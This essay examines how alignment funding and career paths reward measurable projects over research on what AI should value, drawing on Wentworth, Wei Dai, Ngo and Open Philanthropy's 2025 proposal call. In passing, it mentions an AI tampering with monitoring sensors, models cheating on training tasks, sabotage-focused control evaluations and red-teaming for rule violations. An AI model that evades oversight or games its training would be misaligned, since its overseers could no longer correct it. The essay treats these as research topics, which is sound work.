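# How funders, mentors and employers favour measurable alignment projects, and what this does to research on what AI should value

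## What makes an alignment project easy to judge

According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), AI alignment is commonly described as research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and scholars often split the problem into a technical part, how to make a system follow a goal, and a normative part, which goal it ought to follow. People who work on either part depend on grant-makers, mentors, employers and reviewers, who are usually outside the project but have to decide whether it is going well. They can judge some projects in an afternoon, but on others even specialists who have followed the work for years still disagree.

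Alignment projects are hard to judge partly because the word "alignment" covers several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three of them by what researchers want to align, and to what. Some researchers want a system's behaviour on given tasks to match its developer's intentions. Others want AI systems, as society actually uses them, to meet an outside moral or social standard. A third group wants future systems far more capable than today's to have goals that do not lead to a takeover. Only the first group works directly on what the paper calls "locally measurable AI behaviors". The third group does not yet have the systems it wants to align, so it experiments on stand-ins.

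### Narrow and ambitious work

Narrow alignment research tries to make an AI system reliably follow given instructions, rules or intentions. Ambitious alignment research aims to build systems that pursue the right values, or that stay aligned when their capabilities are far above human level.

The contrast is clearest in value learning, which tries to have a machine infer what people want. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a narrow assistant that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious assistant learns people's preferences over the very long run, well enough to rebuild the sort of civilisation they would have wanted if humanity disappeared.

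A typical narrow project trains a chatbot to break fewer of its provider's written rules. A famous ambitious project is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He argued that a superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had longer to deliberate, because their present wishes are confused and inconsistent. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts the proposal among the early versions of ambitious value learning, but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

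The Arbital essay notes that people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. Its author does not see how to solve the ambitious problem, even with unlimited computing power, but thinks narrow work can achieve more than it first appears to. A system that had robustly learned a goal like keeping its user in effective control could be very capable and still leave the large questions for people to settle later.

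Value-specification research is the study of what an AI system should value, whose values count, and how to state those values so that they can guide a system. It overlaps with ambitious work but doesn't cover all of it, since a researcher can study how to keep a superhuman system under control without settling its final values.

### Four properties, three projects

A project is legible if an outsider can judge its progress quickly and with little dispute. Four properties make a project legible. It has an agreed measure of success, so two judges who look at the same result reach the same verdict. Its feedback loop, the time and steps between trying an idea and learning whether it worked, is short, so a first result comes soon. It yields a product that its authors can show to someone else. Finally, some evaluators know the area. All four properties are matters of degree, and three recent projects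 show how widely they can vary.

In *SpecAlign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow rulebooks. They drew ten small rulebooks from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. For each rulebook, one model wrote requests meant to provoke a violation, a second tried to answer within the rules, and a third judged the answer. Whenever the second model broke a rule, the researchers paired its answer with a compliant answer to the same request. They then trained the target model to prefer the compliant answers, using between 277 and 720 pairs per rulebook. On separate test sets, the mean compliance score of GPT-oss-20B rose from 0.83 to 0.92, and the scores of two smaller models rose from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.89 to 0.93. The team used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the answers, and anyone who distrusts its scores can rerun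 the test with a different judge.

The second project, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), proves a theorem about a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options ("arms"), sees an outcome and collects a reward. Ordinary learning theory often assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is the true description of the environment. That assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner, which is why the problem interests alignment researchers. In the "robust" version, each hypothesis describes the world only in part. It gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every arm, and an adversary may choose any of them in each round.

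Let V be the best average reward that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee itself against this adversary. The regret after T rounds is the shortfall from that standard:

R(T) = T·V − (expected total reward over T rounds)

Kosoy and Pathak prove that, for a special linear case, a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm keeps regret over T rounds to about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore falls roughly tenfold when there are a hundred times as many rounds. No learner can improve on √T in the worst case, and several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which very probably rules out any fast algorithm for them.

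Specialists can measure such a result against earlier ones. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) introduced the framework and a first bound. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) tightened the bound so that it grew with the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that dimension, but did not address running time. Kosoy and Pathak then addressed running time.

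The third project is value-specification research. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) ask how an AI should act when ethical theories disagree. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. One holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. A simple duty to help whoever is in immediate danger sends the robot to the patient. A utilitarian calculation, which considers only total well-being, sends it to the insulin, provided its forecast about the blockade is right.

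A standard way to handle such conflicts is to give each theory a weight, called its "credence", with the weights adding up to 1. Each action gets a score under each theory, and the robot takes the action with the highest weighted total. Szabo and Modgil let the weights vary with the circumstances. A small robot with little time forecasts badly, so they multiply the utilitarian theory's weight by 0.1 for the insulin room action only.

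They show that this breaks a rule most people find obvious, the weak Pareto principle, under which the total should rank A above B if every theory does. Suppose the utilitarian theory scores A at 10 and B at 9, and the duty theory scores them at 2 and 1. If circumstances shift the weights for A to 0.1 and 0.9 while B keeps equal weights, A totals 2.8 and B totals 5, so B wins even though both theories rank A higher.

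Anyone can check that sum, but readers can disagree about what it shows. Szabo and Modgil see a variant of Simpson's paradox (where a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data), and they fault aggregation methods that ignore context. Another reader could take the same result as a reason to drop their framework. No proof or experiment settles whether the factor should be 0.1 or 0.6, either. Existing tests of moral reasoning do not help much here. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that they score a model against a human standard, such as an ethicist's answers, which does not carry over to a public with different values. The paper proposes testing structural features of a model's moral reasoning instead, which might one day supply part of a measure.

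| | Fewer broken rules (Wang and colleagues) | Theorem about learning (Kosoy and Pathak) | Weighing moral views (Szabo and Modgil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Compliance score on a test set | Valid proof; growth of regret; running time | None for which weights are right |
| Time to a first result | Short: a small training run | Hard to predict, but weaker bounds serve as milestones | Short for a formal model, open-ended for the moral question |
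| Product to show | Scores, code, training data | Proof and algorithm | Definitions, an argument, a formal result |
| Evaluators | Many machine-learning researchers | A smaller pool of learning theorists | Moral philosophers and AI researchers, with different standards |

The three projects also differ in kind. Empirical research mainly produces experiments on existing AI systems. Formal theory produces mathematical models or theorems, which experts can check without an experiment. Conceptual research produces arguments, definitions or frameworks. Szabo and Modgil's paper contains some formal theory, but its central question is conceptual. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational choice are, also mixes theorems with arguments about definitions.

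Kosoy and Pathak's theorem is legible although it rests on no experiment, so a project can be legible without being empirical. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They call a task "crisp" when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as in proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. They call deciding what a finished paper implies a "fuzzy" task, so an empirical project can have an illegible part too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith groups mathematics with biology and physics because its methods of checking are strong and well established. He puts philosophy among the fields where people can do little except think about the question, and where they have a much weaker record of reaching consensus.

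Judging a result quickly does not settle whether it is useful for alignment. Kosoy and Pathak call their theorem "a small step". *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, a post about the earlier work in the same line, says it is an open question whether algorithms of this type will play any role in the final theory. The rule-breaking score has the same limitation. Researchers want to know whether a deployed system will take a harmful action of its own accord, but, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, they cannot safely let a powerful one try. They measure substitutes instead, and disagree about how much these show about what a deployed system would do.

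### Who judges a newcomer, and when

People enter the field by a rough sequence of steps, starting with reading, though many skip some steps or take two at once. The guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* starts with a five-day and a six-day course from BlueDot, a training organisation, followed by about a month of machine-learning exercises from the ARENA bootcamp. The courses are easy to get into, and learners mostly judge themselves at this stage.

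The next step is a training programme, where a senior researcher supervises a first project. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several full-time programmes that last ten to thirteen weeks. Mentors are the main judges. At MATS, a large programme of this type, candidates apply to mentor streams, each a set of projects that one mentor or team offers. One applicant recorded spending 22 hours on the MATS application in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), with 13 hours on stream-specific applications and the rest on a general form, a coding test and a work test.

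A short grant can then pay for the months between programme and job. The roadmap recommends career-transition funding from BlueDot or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The funder's staff award these grants with little evidence beyond a plan and whatever work the applicant has finished. Established researchers have other sources of funding, such as requests for proposals (RFPs) and regranting. In an RFP, a funder publicly states which projects it wants and the criteria it will use to choose them. In regranting, a funder gives selected individuals a budget to award grants on their own judgement.

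The programme may already have produced the paper. A blog post or preprint can go out without peer review, and the roadmap ranks both below a paper at a major machine-learning conference, where anonymous reviewers decide what is accepted. Journals are slower. Kosoy's 2025 paper, for example, took eight months from submission to publication.

Employers are the last to judge a project. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, reports a rough test from Google DeepMind for engineering candidates, which is whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. The guide also warns that there are fewer jobs in theoretical work. The roadmap estimates that over 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work and describes the rest of the work as essentially mathematical, which leaves no category for conceptual research. *How to be an AI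 safety research engineer* advises people to expect the whole path to take about a year of study and job hunting, and the roadmap gives a median of a year or more. A project that needs two years to produce its first result would have nothing to show at any of these steps.

### Two claims about the preference for legible work

According to the skill-building claim, measurable projects deserve priority because they train researchers who can later take on harder questions. On this view, someone who has run experiments or proved bounds, and learned within months which ideas failed, would bring better judgement to a question like the robot's dilemma.

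The structural-bias claim is that rewarding measurable progress leaves fewer people working on hard-to-measure questions, however important those questions are. This can happen even if every funder and employer thinks the questions matter, as long as each picks the applicants whose progress it can judge. The alignment writers John Wentworth and Wei Dai have made related arguments.

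## The argument that visible progress selects researchers, and the replies

The blog post *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, December 2024) argues that the structural bias has already shaped the field. Wentworth starts from the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. He says most alignment researchers do the same, choosing problems on which they can make progress, whether or not humanity's survival depends on them.

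### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Bob picks debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results. He feels he is making progress, his funders can see it too, and he continues.

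Nobody in this story makes an obvious mistake. Alice is right about her lack of progress, and a funder who stopped paying her would be right that she had produced nothing. But because it is very hard to measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, people judge him on whether he is making progress on something, which is easy to measure, and researchers stay or leave on that basis. Wentworth thinks thousands of such decisions fill a field with people working on easy problems.

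Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which operates before any funder makes a decision. Carol studies the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that they never learn of a failure and can't correct it. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and returns to an easier question. She may justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier question helps, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

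The two mechanisms need different remedies. A longer grant might keep Alice, but it wouldn't help Carol, who left the hard problem within seconds. Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see a way into the problem. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, mainly because physicists know so many mathematical tools that they can borrow one from a similar problem. He wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

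He also concedes that, on his model, the easy problems could still be the right ones, since selection would draw people to them either way. He assumes they are the wrong ones and refers readers to earlier posts for the argument. The story of Alice and Bob therefore explains how hard questions could lose researchers, but it can't show that the loss matters.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose fifty newcomers choose hard questions and fifty choose measurable ones. In each funding round, a person on a hard question has a 0.3 chance of renewal and a person on a measurable question has a 0.7 chance. After three rounds the expected numbers are:

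Hard questions: 50 × 0.3³ = 1.35

Measurable questions: 50 × 0.7³ = 17.15

| Rounds completed | People on hard questions | People on measurable questions | Share of the measurable group that must switch to double the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 15 | 35 | 43% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 17.15 | 8% |

If about 8% of the seventeen survivors now switch to hard questions, they add 1.37 people and double the number working on those questions. A defender of the skill-building claim can point out that this switching rate is very modest, and that those who switch have three rounds of experience.

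Even after doubling, fewer than three of about eighteen researchers would be working on hard questions, in a field that began with an even split. Restoring that split would require 46% of the measurable group to switch. The newcomers to the hard questions would also face the old renewal rate of 0.3, and after one more round fewer than one of them would be left. Switching has a lasting effect only if it continues, or if funders are more patient with researchers who have a track record than with beginners.

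The result depends just as much on whether skills transfer. If someone trained on measurable projects is half as productive on hard questions as a person who worked on hard questions throughout, 16% must switch to add the same amount of work. If the experience makes them twice as productive, 4% is enough. Whether the skill-building claim or the structural-bias claim is right therefore depends largely on the switching rate and the transfer of skills. Programmes that aim to train conceptual researchers offer some evidence on skill transfer.

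The evidence on the first is mostly anecdotal. One junior researcher who replied to Wentworth said that a single good paper greatly benefits its author, because it shows that they can do research and opens later opportunities. That supports the skill-building claim. But he also thought that almost all junior researchers keep grinding out papers for too long, and said he would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. A commenter who defended the MATS training programme wanted some of its graduates to have one or two years of funding to explore, without a six-month grant deadline.

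### What the critics dispute

Several critics think Bob chose well. One wrote in a later review of the post that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, where effort gets results. Another reader defended the drunk, who by searching in the light can at least find a key that happens to be there.

Others doubt that Alice was right to stop. One commenter argued that the known theoretical objections to her problem, and to debate, do not rule out a workable patchwork of partial solutions, and that people often abandon trial and error at the first apparent obstacle. If so, the field lost Alice because she misjudged her problem. Two commenters also wanted researchers to publish their failures. An account of why she could not solve the problem would have given her funder something to judge and saved the next person a few months.

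A harder objection to funding persistence is that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard parts. The lists of core problems that Wentworth's side relies on differ from one another, and Paul Christiano, who developed several of the field's main practical methods, once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list. The commenter who raised this inferred that most people's picture of the problem is wrong, and that those who refuse to give up may spend years on an irrelevant question. He guessed that such persistence has historically set alignment back about as much as streetlighting has. In the worked example, a higher renewal rate for hard questions would keep people on dead ends as well as those on the right track.

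The alignment researcher Leo Gao pointed out that most work in any field is weak, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that he objected to the most popular work being weak, not to the amount of weak work. Gao replied that academics had for years given little attention to the language model papers that later proved most important. The 2020 paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, went almost unnoticed at first. A field can evidently reward the wrong work for years and still advance, but only if someone funds the few people who ignore those rewards.

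In the same exchange, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He thought most of this work was poor too, but that the selection pressures were not too bad, and said the field might plausibly reach the core problems with about ten times as much time. Interpretability is largely empirical, so he does not object to experiments as such.

Wentworth argued that newcomers see no way into the hard problems because the field recruits through university effective altruism clubs, which he said supplied mostly ordinary science undergraduates. A reply from the perspective of MATS put undergraduates at about 20% of its scholars over roughly the last four programmes, and working professionals at about half. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X, among others. These figures weaken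 his explanation but not his selection model, because a working professional on a six-month grant faces the same renewal decision as a student.

The deepest disagreement is over the post's assumptions. One reviewer read 80% of it as Wentworth, who has a taste for physics-style theory, complaining that the average researcher's taste is different. Another commenter, whose view of the field's history was nearly the opposite of Wentworth's, called agent foundations a castle in the clouds and thought the worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. If that is right, the selection Wentworth describes helped alignment. A more favourable reviewer liked the account of people flinching from hard problems but thought researchers could also do great work by following well-developed curiosity, without aiming directly at "the problem".

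### Problems that hold up deployment

Wentworth argues that easy work wastes talent. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some of it does harm. He uses "legible" for problems rather than projects. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution.

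Suppose a company will hold back a powerful system until it reliably refuses to help people build biological weapons. If researchers achieve this in two years instead of five, the company deploys three years sooner, and anyone working on an "illegible" problem, one that its leaders do not recognise, has three fewer years to work on it before deployment. Wei Dai concludes that, for someone worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. He gave few examples at first because he thought readers would dismiss a truly illegible problem as unreal, but he later published a list.

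Wei Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but he decided that he really wanted more people working on problems that leaders do not yet see. A commenter suggested that a philosopher inside Anthropic could make such problems legible to its staff, and Wei Dai agreed.

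Under the structural-bias claim, more money for hard questions would repair the damage. Wei Dai's argument is stronger because it implies that fast progress on legible problems leaves less time for the hard questions even if they are fully staffed. The two arguments overlap because, as he notes, researchers and funders often fail to see the problems that leaders miss.

Most objections dispute the assumption that leaders would wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, produced its "MechaHitler" posts. Another expected competitive pressure to push companies to deploy a system even after someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai answered that his argument can be restated for whichever problems do hold up deployment. This preserves the argument's logic,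 but it then applies to fewer problems, perhaps far fewer. His advice is also weaker, since making a problem visible to leaders gains little time if they deploy regardless.

In a footnote, Wei Dai restates Christiano's older defence of practical work, which is a version of the skill-building claim. Christiano argued that aligning systems much more capable than today's may require knowledge that people can only gain by aligning current ones. He had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. Wei Dai questions how much the later work depends on the earlier, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. In the comments, Wentworth raised a separate worry that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse,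 and gave RLHF as his main example.

One commenter objected that people could postpone most of Wei Dai's philosophical problems until after they had built a very capable AI system, provided the system was corrigible, meaning that it let them correct it. On that view, a shortage of people working on what AI should value is tolerable for now. But the commenter acknowledged that somebody must still decide who may correct the system, and that public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones.

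### Looking back from 2026

By 2026 some people thought the practical approach had largely succeeded. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become more aligned as they become more capable, on several measures including compliance with their developers' written rules, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which disagrees with the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reports that he left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. Wentworth's story doesn't cover this case, in which a researcher leaves hard questions because good scores elsewhere persuade him that nobody needs to answer them.

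Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, drew a much darker conclusion in *What just happened?* (August 2026), which traces how safety researchers came to justify work that mainly made AI systems more capable. Christiano and others presented RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Ngo writes that the next step essentially never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far.

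This is about the closest thing to an observed switching rate in the dispute, and it counts against the skill-building claim. But it covers a few prominent people and comes from a critic with a stake, since Ngo now favours agent foundations. He also concedes that debate, Bob's subject, is the one approach to scalable oversight with substantial theoretical results.

Ngo's history also fits part of Wei Dai's argument. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Staff at OpenAI justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly as research on honesty. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano disputes the importance of RLHF here, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it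 only on good example dialogues.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, accused Ngo of undervaluing legible progress and glamorising illegibility. He argued that practical applications reveal which insights only look real. He also argued that researchers must try simple methods first, so that they have something to compare later methods with. If they skipped RLHF and a model trained through debate did well, they could not tell whether the debate had helped or whether the improvement came only from the human ratings that both methods use. Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he wants researchers to investigate what surprises them. His examples of good work include experiments on current models, so he and Marks disagree less about theory versus experiment than about whether a practical result is the right test.

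Marks accepted part of the challenge. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices and should change course if they had made things worse. But he also wanted the benefits counted, such as today's systems mostly refraining from the damage they could do and reasoning in text that people can read. Ngo doubted that anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Raemon, another commenter, raised Wei Dai's argument. He said companies will solve legible problems anyway, so solving those problems early for them adds no time for work on less legible ones. Someone replied that Raemon had conflated two thresholds, since a problem can be legible enough for a company to want to solve it without being legible enough for the world to pause until it is solved. The reply still accepted that the more legible a problem is, the more likely it is to get adequate attention eventually,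 and the less difference one more researcher makes. This weaker conclusion doesn't depend on legible work being harmful, and it is a good reason to fund neglected questions even if Bob's work is valuable.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) doubts that conceptual work could have won support on its own. Ngo has called the push to engage with mainstream machine learning's way of thinking "a significant mistake". The reply is that new ideas rarely displace old ones without testable results. Early alignment theorists predicted that AI agents would have goals that are hard to foresee. According to the 2026 piece, the evidence that vindicated them came from experiments on language models after 2024, including some in which models cheated on their training tasks. If that is right, conceptual researchers depended on experimental work to show that their concerns were sound.

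Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described what happened when his group passed up visible progress. In early 2023 it saw several ways to make language models more capable, but it wrote none of them up and kept working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, because funders give almost no credit for steps a group decides not to take. Its funding has grown since the start of 2026, but Kulveit still thinks such credit is hard to assign.

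The pressure to show results also affects people who choose empirical work. A commenter on Ngo's post described how it affects newcomers to AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a system that may be misaligned. The commenter said that small grants from Coefficient Giving and the structure of training programmes push these newcomers to start implementing by about the third day. Many may have wasted their time as a result, because they did not know why senior researchers had taken up the subject. The commenter would have had them read and write for six weeks, then spend two weeks proposing experiments a laboratory could run. The commenter thought that mentors and funders might well welcome such a plan, but that junior researchers do not expect them to.

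## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety proposals

Some funders publish what they expect, so newcomers do not always have to guess. On 6 February 2025, Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, announced a request for proposals in technical research. They also published a long guide to the subjects they wanted to fund. It gave criteria for each subject and, for a few, reasons for discouraging applicants. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November and sent out its first newsletter under the new name a month later (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

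### Twenty-one areas and a 300-word first step

Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), and more if it received enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could fund computing costs, a new university laboratory, a research organisation or a single project, which would usually last between six months and two years. Two years is much longer than the six-month grants that commenters on Wentworth's post complained about.

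Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the staff expected to answer within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would probably be enough, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. The 300-word limit is tight for a researcher who must first explain why a question matters or even makes sense, though it leaves plenty of room to name a model, an attack and a score. But the staff told some applicants to revise and resubmit, and urged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they wanted the money.

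The guide has 21 research areas. The staff starred eight as their favourites, left ten unmarked, and put a dagger on three where they would "have a high bar". In most of the starred areas, researchers attack language models or try to catch them misbehaving. They might search for requests that make a model break its developer's rules, for example, or build a model with a hidden fault and see whether standard safety methods find it. Half of the unmarked areas belong to interpretability and related work on making models more transparent. The three areas with a dagger are:

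- more transparent designs for language models
- conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, including some agent foundations
- new agendas for aligning superintelligence, which the funder calls "moonshots"

None of the 21 areas is about what an AI system should value. The closest is an unmarked area on the "psychology" of language models, where one suggested project is to study when models make very different moral decisions from a human in a similar role. A researcher could do that without judging which decision was right. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some projects outside the list but gave priority to those within it, and every project had to study language models or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them. A researcher could therefore have submitted a proposal on whose values count, but would have had no criteria or example projects to work from.

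### Criteria for projects and criteria for people

Open Philanthropy's guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out the detailed criteria. "TAIS" stands for "technical AI safety". A sample of the eligibility requirements shows how they differ between areas.

| Area | Marking | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations (could a misaligned model sabotage its developers?) | Star | Realistic, valuable tasks; a set of safeguards; a strong attacking team that tries to defeat them |
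| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | None | A test in which an attacker with full access to the model tries to recover the knowledge |
| Theory of how training shapes models | None | Realistic assumptions; checks that real neural networks do not commonly violate the theory |
| Conceptual work on AI risk | Dagger | Deep engagement with existing arguments; a record of clear writing on complex topics |
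| The nature of agency (part of the conceptual area) | Dagger | Deep engagement with earlier work; a strong record in philosophically challenging domains |
| New agendas for superintelligence | Dagger | A strong record in a difficult domain with limited feedback loops; a technical core; a case that the central problems are tractable, with some real-world feedback |

The experimental criteria can be exact enough for an applicant to tell evaluators in advance what would count as failure. In the test for removed knowledge, researchers try to make a model forget a set of facts. An attacking team then receives the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and some of the removed facts, and may use any method to restore the model's performance on the rest. If the team succeeds, the model never lost the facts and the removal failed.

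The requirements for conceptual work are mostly about the applicant. This is reasonable when evaluators can't tell whether an argument will lead anywhere, since the applicant's earlier arguments are the next best evidence. But newcomers rarely have a strong record in philosophically challenging domains, even though they can design a good experiment in a few weeks. Someone who finishes a training programme with one empirical paper could apply in most of the 21 areas, but would struggle to qualify for the ones where Wentworth wants more people.

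These requirements also bear on the skill-building claim. A researcher who has spent three years on quick experiments has a record, but not in a domain "with limited feedback loops", so it is unclear how much it would count towards a new agenda for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy did favour empirical experience in applicants who wanted to write about a technical research agenda, preferring those who had done that kind of work first-hand. Someone who had spent a year on control experiments would have an advantage in explaining where control research goes wrong. This is a route from measurable to conceptual work, but it leads to critiques of existing research and not obviously to questions about values.

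One of the starred areas suits theorists. Some misbehaviour is too rare for testers to find, but a widely used system will still produce it eventually. Researchers in this area try to estimate its probability from what happens inside the model, without waiting for it to occur. Suppose a model misbehaves in one response out of a million. A hundred million samples will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. If the rate is one in a trillion, the same precision takes a hundred trillion samples, which is impractical. Open Philanthropy preferred projects that start with events common enough to sample, so that researchers can check a new method against the true rate before they trust it on rarer events. Specialists can judge such work, as they can Kosoy and Pathak's theorem.

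In the unmarked area for theory, the staff warned applicants that they thought it more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's models with thorough experiments "than by doing math or theorizing". They made an exception for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as those that would require searching every possible input. They also expected theory to become more necessary as AI systems grow more capable.

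For research on finding inputs that make models break rules, Open Philanthropy preferred "unambiguous misbehavior", acts that a developer clearly tried to forbid, to cases where it is "genuinely unclear how the model ought to behave". This preference makes sense for that area. If a model helps to build a bomb after its developer trained it to refuse, researchers learn that the training failed. They learn much less if it makes a debatable choice in Szabo and Modgil's burning hospital, because nobody has settled what it should have done. Still, a researcher who follows this preference will choose cases where the question of values is already settled. The preference was optional and applied to one area, so it can't explain why the whole list lacks value-specification research, but the same reasoning applies to almost any test of whether a model follows its rules.

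However, the funder did not always favour work that was easy to measure. In one interpretability area, staff told applicants to avoid "hill-climbing metrics", meaning small changes to a known technique that raise an established score. They were more likely to fund a method that differed substantially from existing ones, if the applicant could justify it. In another, they offered to pay for new benchmarks, because interpretability researchers had never agreed on how to measure progress or on what counts as evidence. An applicant could start from a conceptual argument about what the field should aim for and then turn that aim into a test. A funder can thus pay someone to make a subject easier to evaluate, rather than avoid it because it is hard to evaluate. The guide includes no equivalent offer for moral reasoning, though *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* has since proposed something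 similar for that subject.

### Why three areas had a high bar

Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for transparent designs and for conceptual work. Each topic was promising in the abstract but had long had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". New agendas for superintelligence had "failed to make clear progress", especially towards methods that could match the computing efficiency of current language models. In all three areas, the staff said they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones and advised anyone with another option to take it.

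Open Philanthropy treated some engineering work the same way as conceptual research. Applicants who proposed to design a more transparent language model eventually had to build a working one at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small model. In all three areas, progress has been hard to make or hard to recognise, which fits the structural-bias claim better than it fits a simple dislike of philosophy.

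The high bar for new agendas is in tension with the funder's own account of the problem. Open Philanthropy wanted the call to help make AI systems of roughly human ability safe and to find techniques that would still work on systems far beyond human ability. The staff expected many current methods to fail on the more capable systems, because most of them rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. They wrote that overcoming the remaining barriers seemed to require fundamental research and was unlikely to be straightforward engineering. In the guide, they said that little effort had gone into aligning superintelligence relative to its importance, but they advised applicants to choose another area if they could.

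Open Philanthropy described its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and said it was not meant to show which directions were objectively most important. It expected its priorities to change. These statements are strong evidence that funders can neglect a question they consider important. They also attribute the preference to the knowledge of a few evaluators, which hiring could change.

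Open Philanthropy expected to consider "planning grants" of three or six months for people whose ideas for new superintelligence agendas were not ready. A recipient could write a more detailed proposal, discuss it with advisers, look for co-founders and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. Evaluators would then have more to judge than a first sketch, but the recipient would still have to produce a convincing proposal in about the time it took Wentworth's Alice to find out that she was stuck. Some conceptual researchers could also apply to Coefficient Giving's separate call for AI governance proposals, which covered strategic analysis and the study of possible threats.

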